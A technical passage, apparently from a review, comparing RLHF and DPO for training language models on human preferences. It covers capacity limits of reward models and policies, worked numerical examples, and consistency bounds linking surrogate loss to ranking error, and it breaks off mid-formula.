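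A more basic difficulty is that the null-space constraint can rule out every nonzero $\delta$ in a large model. In the theory, $\delta$ has an entry for every possible prompt-response pair, far more than there are parameters, so many nonzero values satisfy the constraint. In practice, $\delta$ has entries only for the responses in the training data. With 340,000 comparisons, the constraint requires 680,000 gradient vectors, weighted by the entries of $\delta$, to sum to zero in a space of 8 billion dimensions. So few vectors in so large a space are normally linearly independent, and when they are, the only solution is $\delta = 0$ and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO.

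Gopalan and colleagues avoid this outcome in their implementation by relaxing the constraint. For large models, they replace it with a penalty computed on each batch of four comparisons per device, and add a term that rewards nonzero values of $\delta$ "to avoid the trivial solution". The reported gains therefore probably come from different offsets than those in the theorem.

If the gradients of the training responses are linearly independent, a small change in the parameters can, to first order, give those responses any rewards. The model then has enough capacity for its training data, as in the earlier result that a large enough network can fit any finite dataset. The projection theorem covers a different case, in which comparisons are unlimited and the set of responses is too large for the model to fit. Shared parameters still determine how a fine-tuned model behaves on new responses,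 but when the model can fit its whole dataset, its errors on those responses come from generalising from a finite sample.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave a competing justification for offsets of this kind. They added one to each comparison in the DPO loss because they suspected that some labels were wrong. Their method penalises the absolute size of the offsets, so most stay at zero. When the policy's implied preference strongly contradicts a label, the offset compensates for the mismatch and limits that comparison's influence on training. With Llama 2 7B as the model and Claude 3 as the judge, this version beat DPO on both dialogue and summarisation. They took the result as a sign that both datasets contained some corrupted labels.

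Each group thus inferred a cause from the success of a similar remedy, but one inferred wrong labels and the other a limited model. An offset on each comparison can absorb either kind of error. One test to distinguish these causes would replace AuxDPO's penalty on $\delta$ with one of equal strength that ignores the gradients. If the gains survived, they would not be due to the null space. Another test would generate preferences from a known reward, so that no label is corrupted, and check whether AuxDPO's advantage over DPO disappears as the policy class grows to include the optimum. In his talk, Gopalan claimed only that AuxDPO can alleviate "some, if not all" of DPO's problems.

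## When models are too weak, is RLHF or DPO better?

With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the better method depends on which model is too weak. RLHF is at least as good as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward. DPO is at least as good when the reward model cannot, provided the policy class contains the best policy. When the reward model and the policy class both fall short, either method can do better. Shi and colleagues proved this in a paper released in May 2025 and presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

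They rate a policy by its value,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

which is the RLHF objective with the true reward in place of the learned one. Both methods learn from pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy, which excludes the lopsided mixtures of comparisons that did the most damage in the example of Gopalan and colleagues.

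| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | Both reach the best policy | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy class does not** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win; a tie if both classes express the same rewards |

If the policy and reward classes are both large enough, RLHF recovers the true reward and then finds $\pi^*$, which also minimises the DPO loss. If only the policy class is too small, RLHF still learns the true reward, so its second stage maximises $V$ over the policy class. DPO's solution cannot have a higher value because it belongs to the same class. If only the reward class is too small, RLHF optimises its policy against a distorted reward, while DPO is unaffected because it never uses a reward model.

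These inequalities follow almost directly from the definitions. It takes an example to show that the methods can really differ.

### Two good responses and a bad one

Suppose a prompt has two good responses, each with reward 12, and a bad one with reward 0. The reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$. The policy class is the same one-parameter family as before, with probabilities proportional to $[e^t, e^{-t}, 1]$, but now $t$ must lie between −2 and 2. Raising $t$ makes one good response more likely and the other less likely.

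DPO leaves $t$ at 0 because comparisons between the first good response and the bad one push $t$ up as hard as comparisons between the second good response and the bad one push it down, and annotators split evenly between the two good ones. RLHF moves $t$ to one end of its range because concentrating probability on a single good response also takes probability away from the bad one. The values below are new calculations for this example, which Shi and colleagues use in one of their proofs.

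| Policy | P(first good) | P(second good) | P(bad) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $t = 0$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 8.0 |
| RLHF, $t = 2$ | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 9.9 |
| Best policy of any kind | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.000003 | 11.6 |

DPO chooses the policy with the lowest value in the class because that policy fits the preferences best. Any other $t$ would imply that annotators prefer one good response to the other.

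DPO returns the uniform policy regardless of $\beta$ and the reward gap between good responses and the others. RLHF moves away from the uniform policy only if that gap exceeds $3\beta$. Below this threshold, the penalty outweighs the gain in reward, so the two methods tie. The threshold is easy to pass in practice. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is a reward gap of 0.3, at which annotators would choose the good response only 57% of the time.

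Moving the restriction from the policy to the reward model reverses the result. Suppose the policy is unrestricted, but the reward model must score the bad response exactly midway between the two good ones. Its best fit gives all three the same score. With no difference in reward to optimise, RLHF returns the reference policy, which has a value of 8.0, while DPO reaches 11.6.

### When both models are too weak

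Developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same pretrained network, so the two may be able to express the same rewards. Shi and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO then perform equally well, even if neither model can express the true reward. RLHF's reward model and DPO's implicit reward minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so training gives the same reward function in both cases. The DPO policy is already optimal for that function, so RLHF's second stage produces the same policy. RLHF's advantage in Gopalan and colleagues' example therefore depended on its reward model being able to express more rewards than the policy could.

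If one class is strictly larger than the other, either method may do better. In one of Shi and colleagues' constructions, the two good responses are worth 1 each and $\beta = 0.1$. The reward class contains a single function, which scores the good responses 0.1 and −0.1 and the bad one 0, so it wrongly ranks one good response below the bad one. RLHF still produces a policy with value 0.729, because this function happens to break the tie that keeps DPO at the uniform policy. DPO has a richer class to choose from but gets only 0.667.

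In another construction, RLHF has the richer reward class, but DPO learns the better policy. The reward model overstates the gap between good and bad responses by a factor of two, so RLHF moves further from the reference policy than the true reward justifies. This proves that a larger reward class can hurt, but the difference in value is only about 0.000005, so it doesn't show that the harm would be noticeable.

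Shi and colleagues conclude from these cases that each method returns the best available policy for the reward it has learned, so the better method is the one that learns the better reward. In the 0.729 example, the reward that fits the preference data less well gives the better policy, so fit can't be the measure of a reward's quality. In an appendix, they derive a more suitable measure for the case where the policy class can express every reward in the reward class. To raise the value of the final policy, training should reduce the squared error in reward gaps, averaged over pairs drawn from the policy that the reward will produce. Standard reward modelling instead reduces a logistic loss averaged over pairs from the reference policy.

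### What fresh labels can repair

Online DPO is meant to correct this difference in sampling. As the policy changes, annotators compare its current responses, and DPO trains on the new comparisons. Shi and colleagues analyse it with a sampling scheme called PILAF. The logistic loss gives little weight to pairs for which the model already implies a large reward gap, and PILAF compensates by drawing such pairs more often. If the implicit reward is already close to the true one, following the gradient of the online loss is then nearly the same as following the gradient of $V$.

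How near depends on the scale of the rewards. Let $R$ be the range of the true reward and $\delta$ the largest error in any implicit reward gap. The weight that training gives each pair can be off by a relative error of at most

$$\frac{\delta}{6\sqrt{3}\;\sigma'(R+\delta)},$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. With $\delta = 1$, this is about 0.6 when $R = 0.4$ but about 14 when $R = 4$, which guarantees nothing.

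Better sampling doesn't help in the example with two equally good responses. Annotators still split evenly between them, and any policy with nonzero $t$ is inconsistent with that split, so the online loss pushes $t$ back to 0. This happens with PILAF and when both responses are sampled directly from the current policy.

Online DPO does help when one response is clearly the best. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0, and a reward model that can express only what the policy can, RLHF and ordinary DPO both settle at $t \approx 0.76$, with a value of about 15.6. They stop there because a higher $t$ would put the middle response even further below the worst one, contrary to the comparisons between those two. Under online DPO, these comparisons become rare as the policy shifts towards the best response, so $t$ rises all the way to 2, where the value is about 20.3. By then, the best and worst responses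 are compared about 55 times as often as the middle and worst.

Shi and colleagues present this as a case where online DPO beats RLHF, but only online DPO keeps receiving new comparisons. Their RLHF fits its reward model once, to the original comparisons. The example is therefore better evidence for collecting new labels than for doing without a reward model.

### Experiments with frozen layers

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to give safe answers. They used an existing harmlessness model, also built on GPT-2 Large, as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its blocks (the repeated layers of a transformer). To weaken the reward model, they trained only its output head and last block. They ran each experiment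 with three random seeds.

| Case | Reward used by RLHF | Trainable part of the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither weak | True reward | All of it | RLHF's lead grows with the reward scale |
| Weak policy | True reward | Second half of the blocks | RLHF ahead |
| Weak reward model | Learned by head and last block | All of it | DPO ahead |
| Both weak | Learned by head and last block | Second half of the blocks | DPO ahead |

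The results match the theory, but the two methods differ in more than capacity. These runs use online DPO, which gets exact preference probabilities for its own samples from the true reward. The weak reward model learned from a fixed set of 9,000 comparisons. So when DPO beat RLHF with a weak reward model, it had better information as well as one fewer restricted model. A fairer test would include a reward model trained on the same 9,000 comparisons with no frozen layers. If RLHF still lost, frozen layers would not be the reason.

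The weak-policy result has a similar complication. If the rewards are large enough, RLHF can beat online DPO even when the whole policy is trainable. RLHF's lead with half the blocks frozen is therefore evidence about capacity only to the extent that it exceeds the lead with none frozen.

Freezing layers imitates one feature of the theory well. The policies reachable with half the blocks frozen are a subset of those reachable with all blocks trainable, and both sets contain the same reference policy. Comparing a small model with a large one would change the reference policy too. But a half-frozen GPT-2 Large still has hundreds of millions of trainable parameters, many more than it should need to fit responses to 10,000 training prompts. Nobody checked whether the best policy lies outside the half-frozen set and inside the full one. A frozen network also keeps all the features it learned in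 pretraining, which a network that is small from the start may lack.

### Why the policy has the harder target

The four cases treat a weak reward model and a weak policy as equally likely. Shi and colleagues argue that when the two are the same size, the policy is more likely to be too weak, because it has to represent something more complicated.

A reward model scores a finished response, but a language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it has to allow for how the response is likely to continue. Write $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$ and $y_{\le t}$ for the tokens up to and including it. The best policy picks the next token with probability

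$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\beta}\Big).$$

For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the whole response. For any earlier token it is an average over the next token $s$ that the reference policy might write:

$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\exp\!\Big(\frac{q^*(s\mid x,y_{\le t})}{\beta}\Big).$$

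So $q^*$ is a value function for unfinished responses, and it mixes the reward with the reference policy's habits at every step.

For example, suppose each response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 if the second is correct. After first token A, the reference policy gets the second one right 90% of the time, and after B only 10% of the time. A reward model can compute the reward from the second token alone. But with $\beta = 1$, $q^*$ is 0.93 for A and 0.16 for B, so the best policy raises the odds of A over B by a factor of about 2.2, even though the reward doesn't depend on the first token. The policy therefore has to represent how often the reference policy gets the second token right after each first token.

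Shi and colleagues suggest that this is why developers can often use a small reward model but not a small policy. Their explanation is plausible but unproven. A policy starts training as a copy of the reference policy, so it already contains much of what $q^*$ requires, and how much capacity the rest takes is an empirical question.

### A gap without misspecification

A harder target can put DPO at a disadvantage even when the policy class contains that target, because a more complicated function takes more data to learn. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task with two-token responses. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the first token, plus a term for the second token. Only $k$ of the $d$ weights are nonzero, as would be the case if people's preferences depended on a few factors.

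A reward model has to learn those sparse weights. DPO has to learn the same weights plus the contribution of $q^*$, which in this construction depends on all $d$ features, so its target is dense. With $n$ comparisons, the mean squared error in reward gaps is, up to constants:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward learning, searching over all sets of $k$ features | $k\log d\,/\,n$ |
| Reward learning, with a penalty that favours small weights | $\sqrt{k\log d\,/\,n}$ |
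| DPO | $d\,/\,n$ |

Both classes contain their targets, so in Bottou and Bousquet's terms this is all estimation error.

The size of the advantage depends on how sparse real preferences are. Shi and colleagues cite measurements showing that 4.2% to 7.5% of the weights were enough for an effective reward model. With 1,000 features and 50 nonzero weights, $k\log d$ is about 345, so reward learning would have roughly a third of DPO's error. The search that achieves this is impractical when there are many features, and the practical, penalised version has a weaker guarantee. The proof that no estimator can beat $d/n$ for DPO needs at least about $d^2$ comparisons, a million in this case. With that many, the penalised method's error bound is 0.019, against 0.001 for DPO, so the theorem establishes a clear advantage only for the impractical search.

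The construction also favours reward learning in two less obvious ways. First, only the reward model uses a method designed for sparse weights, whereas developers normally train reward models by plain maximum likelihood. Second, the proof treats DPO's dense term as unknown, although here the features and the reference policy determine it. Computing that term and subtracting it would recover the sparse target. For real text, however, this would mean computing the value function, which is what reinforcement learning does in RLHF's second stage.

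In a further experiment with GPT-2 Large, the researchers trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, labelled for either safety or overall quality. The reward models were more accurate than the DPO policies when data was scarce. This supports the claim that reward models need less data, but it doesn't show that sparsity is the reason.

### Checking and writing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues argued in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (March 2025), two months before Shi and colleagues' paper, that RLHF's advantage comes from having an easier function to learn. They first proved a result that makes this advantage puzzling: if the reward class and the policy class express the same rewards, RLHF and direct maximum likelihood return the same policy, regardless of the quantity or coverage of the data. One version of the theorem omits the reference policy and does not require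 either class to contain the true reward. The version with a reference policy assumes that the policy class contains the solutions of the unrestricted problem. Shi and colleagues' tie result removes that assumption.

In practice, two-stage RLHF usually performs better than DPO. This is odd, because a reward model trained on a set of comparisons cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons themselves.

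Swamy and colleagues reproduced the gap by training Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Both methods used the same starting model, comparisons and DPO optimiser. For two-stage training, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. They call this online DPO, but it uses no new human judgements, so it is a form of RLHF and not the online DPO that Shi and colleagues analyse. With GPT-4o as judge, two-stage training clearly beat ordinary DPO.

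They then tested several possible explanations, some from earlier work and some of their own.

| Proposed explanation | What they did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training stays closer to the reference policy | Used the same penalty for both | The gap remained |
| It is an easier optimisation problem | Nearly tripled the training set with extra prompts, labelled by the reward model | Almost no improvement |
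| Reward models make better use of varied data | Collected comparisons only from the starting model's own summaries | A two-stage round still improved the DPO policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | Compared accuracy on familiar ones | Reward models were already better there |

The last of these results leaves open why a reward model would be more accurate than an implicit reward built on the same network and trained on the same data.

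Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, which means that for many tasks checking an answer is simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, a model can recognise a successful route by learning only to check that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but to produce one it must know which way to turn at every point. They suppose that neural networks need less data to find simple functions, even when the class also contains complicated ones. Reward modelling then finds a simple reward, and reinforcement learning computes the best policy for it. This two-step method searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches the whole policy class.

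A theorem supports part of this. If the policy class can express the best policy for the learned reward, and the restricted set of rewards contains the implicit reward of the best-fitting policy, then RLHF is equivalent to maximum likelihood over the smaller set of policies corresponding to those rewards. The theorem applies to any restricted set of rewards, so it doesn't show that real training favours simple ones.

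If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they cut the summaries to two words, two-stage training improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. When they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a particular human-written one, two-stage training brought no improvement. An extra round of ordinary DPO raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

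Both results agree with the prediction, but other explanations would also account for them. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. ROUGE-L depends on a reference summary that isn't in the reward model's input, so the reward model probably approximates the metric poorly, and a poor reward model wouldn't help under any theory.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation for why implicit rewards generalise worse. Razin, Lin and colleagues find, in both theory and experiments, that an implicit reward relies more on superficial cues from particular tokens, while a separate output head uses the network's internal representation of the text. On this explanation, the disadvantage comes from how the model computes its score, so it could arise even when checking a response is no easier than writing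 one.

Swamy and colleagues also found that the size of the reward model hardly mattered. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out summaries about as well as those of equal size, and much larger ones did no better, which suggests that judging these summaries takes little capacity. This isn't true of every task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to judge its own responses to mathematics problems with hard-to-check answers. The model learned to do this only to a limited extent, and using it as the reward model did not improve the policy. The main experiments paired the same policy with a judge of 32 billion parameters. For problems like these, the reward model may well be the weaker part.

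### Capacity or quantity of data?

Both papers find that RLHF and DPO perform equally well when they can express the same rewards, and both trace DPO's difficulty to the value function that a policy has to encode. Shi and colleagues' sparse-reward task is also a concrete example of Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, with "simple" defined as "few nonzero weights".

Swamy and colleagues expect the gap between RLHF and DPO to vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the right behaviour everywhere. In Shi and colleagues' weak-policy case, the gap would remain even then, because more data doesn't increase the policy's capacity.

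The natural test is to add data and see whether the gap closes. Swamy and colleagues found that two-stage training kept a roughly constant lead of 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the size of their preference dataset. They conclude that summarisation needs far more comparisons than they had. But a policy class that is too small would also produce a constant lead, so the result doesn't favour either explanation. Shi and colleagues cite other results from the same paper to support their weak-policy case, but those results don't establish that the Pythia models were too small for the task.

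Work on factual knowledge gives some indirect evidence that data can close such gaps. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), language models trained on invented facts could recognise a fact before they could state it. This gap tended to close with further exposure, and closed faster in larger models, but Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) kept a gap throughout training. The training loss alone did not reveal the gap, since it could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

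Larger models don't necessarily gain less from a separate judge. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to write using pairwise judgements of its output. The trained model's win rate against its own starting point rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. If such training helped only because small policies lack capacity, we would expect the gain to shrink with size. However, these results don't compare the method with DPO, and larger models may simply be better judges.

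## Does a low training loss mean that responses are ranked correctly?

A training loss close to zero means that the model ranks nearly all of its training pairs correctly. But annotators disagree, which keeps the average loss on human preferences well above zero however good the model is. A loss close to the lowest value that the model class can reach does not guarantee correct rankings. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves that for some model classes, a model can get arbitrarily close to that minimum and still get every ranking wrong.

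### Why training minimises a substitute

The model ranks a pair of responses wrongly when $u$, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one, is negative. The ranking error is the share of pairs with negative $u$. Gradient-based training can't minimise this error directly, because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no rankings, so the error's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Developers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function $\Phi(u)$ that falls as $u$ rises. The logistic loss, $\Phi(u) = \log(1+e^{-u})$, is 1.31 at $u=-1$, 0.69 at 0, 0.31 at 1 and 0.05 at 3.

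Every wrongly ranked pair costs at least $\log 2$, about 0.69, and no pair costs less than zero. Therefore

$$\text{ranking error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average loss}}{\log 2}.$$

If the average loss is 0.07, at most about 10% of the pairs can be wrong, whatever the model class.

This inequality is much less useful when annotators disagree. If 75% of them prefer one response and 25% the other, no model can bring the average loss on that pair below 0.56. Dividing by $\log 2$ then gives an upper bound of 81% on the error, although a model that ranks the pair correctly contradicts only 25% of the annotators. Theorists therefore subtract the lowest achievable values from the loss and the error, and try to show that a small excess loss implies a small excess ranking error.

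### Consistency over all functions

A surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if, for every distribution of data, driving the excess loss to zero also drives the excess ranking error to zero. Each excess is measured relative to the best of all measurable functions (in effect, any function at all). *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) traces the main results for classification to Tong Zhang (2004), Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) and Steinwart (2007).

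For Bradley-Terry preferences, a short calculation shows that the logistic loss has this property, and at what rate. Let $p$ be the true probability that annotators prefer the first response and $q$ the model's probability. The excess loss on the pair is the divergence $d(p\,\|\,q)$, which is at least $2(p-q)^2$ by Pinsker's inequality. If the model ranks the pair wrongly, $p$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of one half, so the excess ranking error, $|2p-1|$, is at most $2|p-q|$. Combining the two and averaging over pairs gives

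$$\text{excess ranking error} \;\le\; \sqrt{2\times\text{excess loss}}.$$

A function with an excess loss of 0.005 makes at most 10% more ranking errors than the best possible function. Zhong proves that for smooth surrogate losses, this bound typically grows as the square root of the excess loss when the excess loss is near zero.

None of this carries over to a restricted class, because its lowest-loss policy may not make the fewest ranking errors. For example, if middle–worst comparisons are three times as common as each of the other two kinds, the three-response policy of Gopalan and colleagues has its lowest loss at $a \approx -0.075$, where it contradicts 51.6% of the annotators' judgements. Any positive $a$ would contradict only 48.4%. However, positive values of $a$ lower the expected reward below the untrained model's, so ranking error is also an imperfect measure of what preference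 training should achieve.

The problem can arise even when the model class contains the best decision rule. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, construct a classification task with two features, where the probability of a positive label is $\sigma(2x_1/x_2)$. If a false alarm counts nine times as heavily as a miss, the best rule is to flag a case when $x_1 > 1.1\,x_2$. A linear model can express this rule, but the one with the lowest logistic loss ignores $x_2$ because of a symmetry in the data, and no threshold on $x_1$ alone reproduces the sloping boundary. A hinge loss with the same weighting recovers the boundary with the same linear class, and the logistic loss recovers it with an unrestricted class. Finocchiaro and colleagues also found such gaps on public classification datasets,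 particularly with very simple models.

### Bounds for a particular model class

Zhong credits Long and Servedio with arguing in 2013 for $\mathcal H$-consistency, a notion of consistency tied to the hypothesis set $\mathcal H$ in use. In their experiments, some losses that were $\mathcal H$-consistent but not Bayes-consistent performed significantly better than one that was Bayes-consistent. In *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* (2020), Mingyuan Zhang and Shivani Agarwal considered a loss that fails when training uses only linear models. They designed a larger class of piecewise linear functions and showed that the extra capacity during training makes the loss give consistent results for linear models.

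These notions describe only the limit of zero excess loss. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, introduced bounds that also hold for a model trained on a finite sample. Let $\mathcal R(h)$ be the ranking error of $h$ and $\mathcal R^*(\mathcal H)$ the lowest in the class, and let a subscript $\Phi$ mark the same quantities for the surrogate loss. An $\mathcal H$-consistency bound has the form

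$$\mathcal R(h) - \mathcal R^*(\mathcal H) + \mathcal M(\mathcal H) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(\mathcal R_\Phi(h) - \mathcal R_\Phi^*(\mathcal H) + \mathcal M_\Phi(\mathcal H)\big),$$

for every $h$ in the class, where $\Gamma$ is a non-decreasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$. The extra terms are minimizability gaps. With $\mathcal C(h)$ for the expected ranking error of $h$ on a single pair,

$$\mathcal M(\mathcal H) = \mathcal R^*(\mathcal H) - \mathbb E_{(x,y,y')}\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathcal C(h)\Big].$$

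This is the lowest average error that a single model in the class can reach, minus the lowest average error possible if a different model in the class could be used for each pair. $\mathcal M_\Phi$ is the same difference for the surrogate loss.

The two-prompt policy with one shared parameter can fit either prompt perfectly but not both, so it has large minimizability gaps of 0.21 for the logistic loss and 0.23 for the ranking error. Since the policy can fit each pair separately, the square-root function above still serves as $\Gamma$. At the exact minimum of the loss, the bound then guarantees only that the excess ranking error is at most $\sqrt{2\times 0.21} - 0.23$, or about 0.41. The actual excess is zero, because DPO's solution answers both prompts more often than not and no other setting makes fewer ranking errors. But when the minimizability gap is large, the theory can't rule out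 a bad result, even after perfect training.

The minimizability gap measures how much the loss increases because all pairs share the same parameters. A model class may also be unable to give even a single pair the scores it needs, and the gap does not include the loss this causes.

### A pair that no model can separate

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates*, first showed that ranking has no meaningful bound of this kind for commonly used linear models and neural networks. Mohri and Zhong adapted the result to language models. They make three assumptions about the class of scoring functions:

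- For any pair of responses, some member of the class ranks it correctly, whichever response is the better one. They call such a class regular.
- The class contains the zero function, which gives every response a score of 0.
- For every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a prompt with two different responses whose scores differ by less than $\epsilon$ under every member of the class. They call this equicontinuity.

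Under these assumptions, any $\Gamma$ that is continuous at 0 and satisfies the bound for every distribution must have $\Gamma(t) \ge 1$ for all $t \ge 0$. The bound is therefore trivial, because ranking error never exceeds 1.

A single pair of responses is enough for the proof. Suppose that the data consist only of this pair, that every annotator prefers the same response, and that no function in the class can separate the two scores by $\epsilon = 0.01$ or more. Some function in the class ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest possible ranking error is 0. But its score gap is below 0.01, so its loss is at least $\log(1+e^{-0.01})$, or 0.688. The zero function's loss is only slightly higher, at 0.693. It scores the responses equally, and under Mohri and Zhong's rule for ties, this counts as a wrong ranking, so its error is 1.

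With a single pair in the data, both minimizability gaps are zero, so the error can be 100% even when the excess loss is only 0.005. Over all functions, the same excess loss allowed an error of at most 10%. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the excess loss approaches zero while the error stays at 100%.

The loss in this example is about 0.69 throughout, which is what a model gets by guessing. The proof shows that a bad loss may be nearly the best that the class can achieve. It doesn't show that a model can have a loss near zero and still rank badly, which is impossible because the ranking error is never more than the loss divided by $\log 2$, a special case of an inequality in *Mind the Gap*. Mohri and Zhong therefore overstate their result when their abstract says that minimising the surrogate loss "to zero can leave the true ranking error arbitrarily high". The lay summary on the conference site makes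 the same mistake when it describes a model that appears to perform perfectly on the surrogate while ranking responses incorrectly.

### Does the theorem apply to language models?

The argument does not depend on the rule for ties. A regular class also contains a member that ranks the pair strictly the wrong way, and its loss is close to the minimum because its score gap is also smaller than $\epsilon$. The zero function arises naturally in DPO, where the policy before training has an implicit reward of zero for every response.

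The equicontinuity assumption is harder to defend. Standard equicontinuity at a point means that all members of the class vary little near that point. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, derive it from limits on a network's weights. For one hidden layer, with limits $W$ and $\Lambda$ on the two layers of weights, the scores of two inputs at distance $d$ can differ by at most $\Lambda W d$. Mohri and Zhong need only one barely separable pair for each $\epsilon$, and this weaker condition makes their theorem stronger. They argue that language models satisfy it because they represent continuous mappings. But the condition requires a single limit on the score gap that holds for every model in the class, which the continuity of each model does not guarantee.

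The theorem also requires infinitely many pairs. If developers cap the length of prompts and responses, the number of possible pairs is huge but finite. For each pair, there is a largest gap that the class can produce. Let $K$ be the smallest of these gaps. $K$ can't be zero, since a regular class can rank each pair either way. For $\epsilon$ below $K$, no pair meets the condition, so no regular class on length-limited text satisfies the theorem's assumptions. However, a model with an excess loss of about $K/2$ can still wrongly rank the pair whose largest gap is $K$. This is a concern only if $K$ is small compared with the excess loss that remains after training.

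Mohri and Zhong also prove a positive theorem under different assumptions about language models. It assumes a finite set of pairs with unanimous, non-contradictory labels and a class in which some member ranks them all correctly. The class must also contain every model obtained by multiplying a member's logits (the scores that determine its output probabilities) by a positive number. Scaling up the logits then drives the ordinary DPO loss to zero, and the ranking error is zero as well. A regular class whose scores can be scaled up freely can separate every pair by any margin, so it cannot be equicontinuous in Mohri and Zhong's sense. The two theorems therefore cannot both apply to the same class of scoring functions.

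For a developer with a fixed dataset and a large network, the positive theorem is the more relevant of the two, but it adds little to the simple inequality, which already shows that every pair is ranked correctly once the average loss over $n$ equally common pairs falls below $(\log 2)/n$. The theorem also does not cover new prompts, and unlimited scaling moves the policy ever further from the reference policy, which the KL penalty was meant to prevent.

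The negative theorem also describes the worst case over data distributions, and its proof puts all the data on the least separable pair of responses. If such pairs made up 2% of a dataset, they could add at most 2 percentage points to the ranking error. The proof assumes that annotators agree completely about a pair to which the model must give nearly equal scores. Near-synonyms are likely to get nearly equal scores, but annotators should split about evenly between responses that mean the same thing, and either ranking does little harm. Two medical answers that recommend 10 mg and 100 mg of a drug would be a worrying example, if some class of reward models could not give them clearly different scores.

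An image-ranking experiment by Mao and colleagues gives some idea of how common this difficulty is. They trained a network to order pairs of CIFAR-10 images by their labels, then let it abstain, for a fixed penalty, on pairs of images closer together than some threshold. Without abstention, it misranked 8.3% of pairs. At a threshold of 0.3, it never abstained, because no test pair was that close. At 0.7, the results for different penalties imply that it abstained on about 7% of pairs, and that its error rate was about 11% on those and 8% on the rest. Close pairs were harder to rank than other pairs, but much easier than in the worst case.

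Allowing abstention also gives a bound that depends explicitly on capacity. For a linear model with weight limit $W$, trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-u)$, and allowed to abstain on pairs closer than $\gamma$, the excess error (including the penalty for abstentions) is at most the excess loss divided by $\min(W\gamma, 1)$, apart from minimizability gaps. Lowering $W$ from 1 to 0.1 at $\gamma = 1$ therefore makes the guarantee ten times weaker.

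### Can a margin restore the guarantee?

Mohri and Zhong's remedy is a margin, a minimum gap between the scores of any two responses. Suppose that every member of the class separates every pair by at least $\gamma$, and that for each pair some members reach exactly $\gamma$ in either direction. A model that ranks a pair wrongly then has a gap of $-\gamma$ or worse, which costs noticeably more than the right ranking. For any convex, non-increasing surrogate, and leaving out minimizability gaps, this gives

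$$\text{excess ranking error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{excess loss}}{\Phi(-\gamma)-\Phi(\gamma)}.$$

For DPO, the denominator is $\beta\gamma$ if $\gamma$ is the gap in log-probability ratios before multiplying by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, an excess loss of 0.01 means the excess error is at most 10%.

No useful language model can meet this condition. Mohri and Zhong point out that a continuous network that prefers "yes" to "no" after one prompt and "no" to "yes" after another must score the two equally at some point between the two prompts. The exceptions they list are models whose preferences don't depend on the prompt and models with jumps in their output, such as decision trees. The number of possible responses also makes the condition impossible to meet. If any two responses to a prompt must differ in score by at least $\gamma$, the scores of $N$ responses must span at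 least $(N-1)\gamma$. There are $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and no network could output scores over a range that large.

They therefore put the margin into the loss instead. A margin-shifted loss, $\Phi(u-\gamma)$, treats a pair as if its gap were smaller by $\gamma$, so that the model keeps widening gaps that are already on the correct side. The corresponding bound, again without minimizability gaps, is

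$$\text{excess ranking error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{excess shifted loss}}{\Phi(-\gamma)} + \mathcal A_\gamma(\mathcal H),$$

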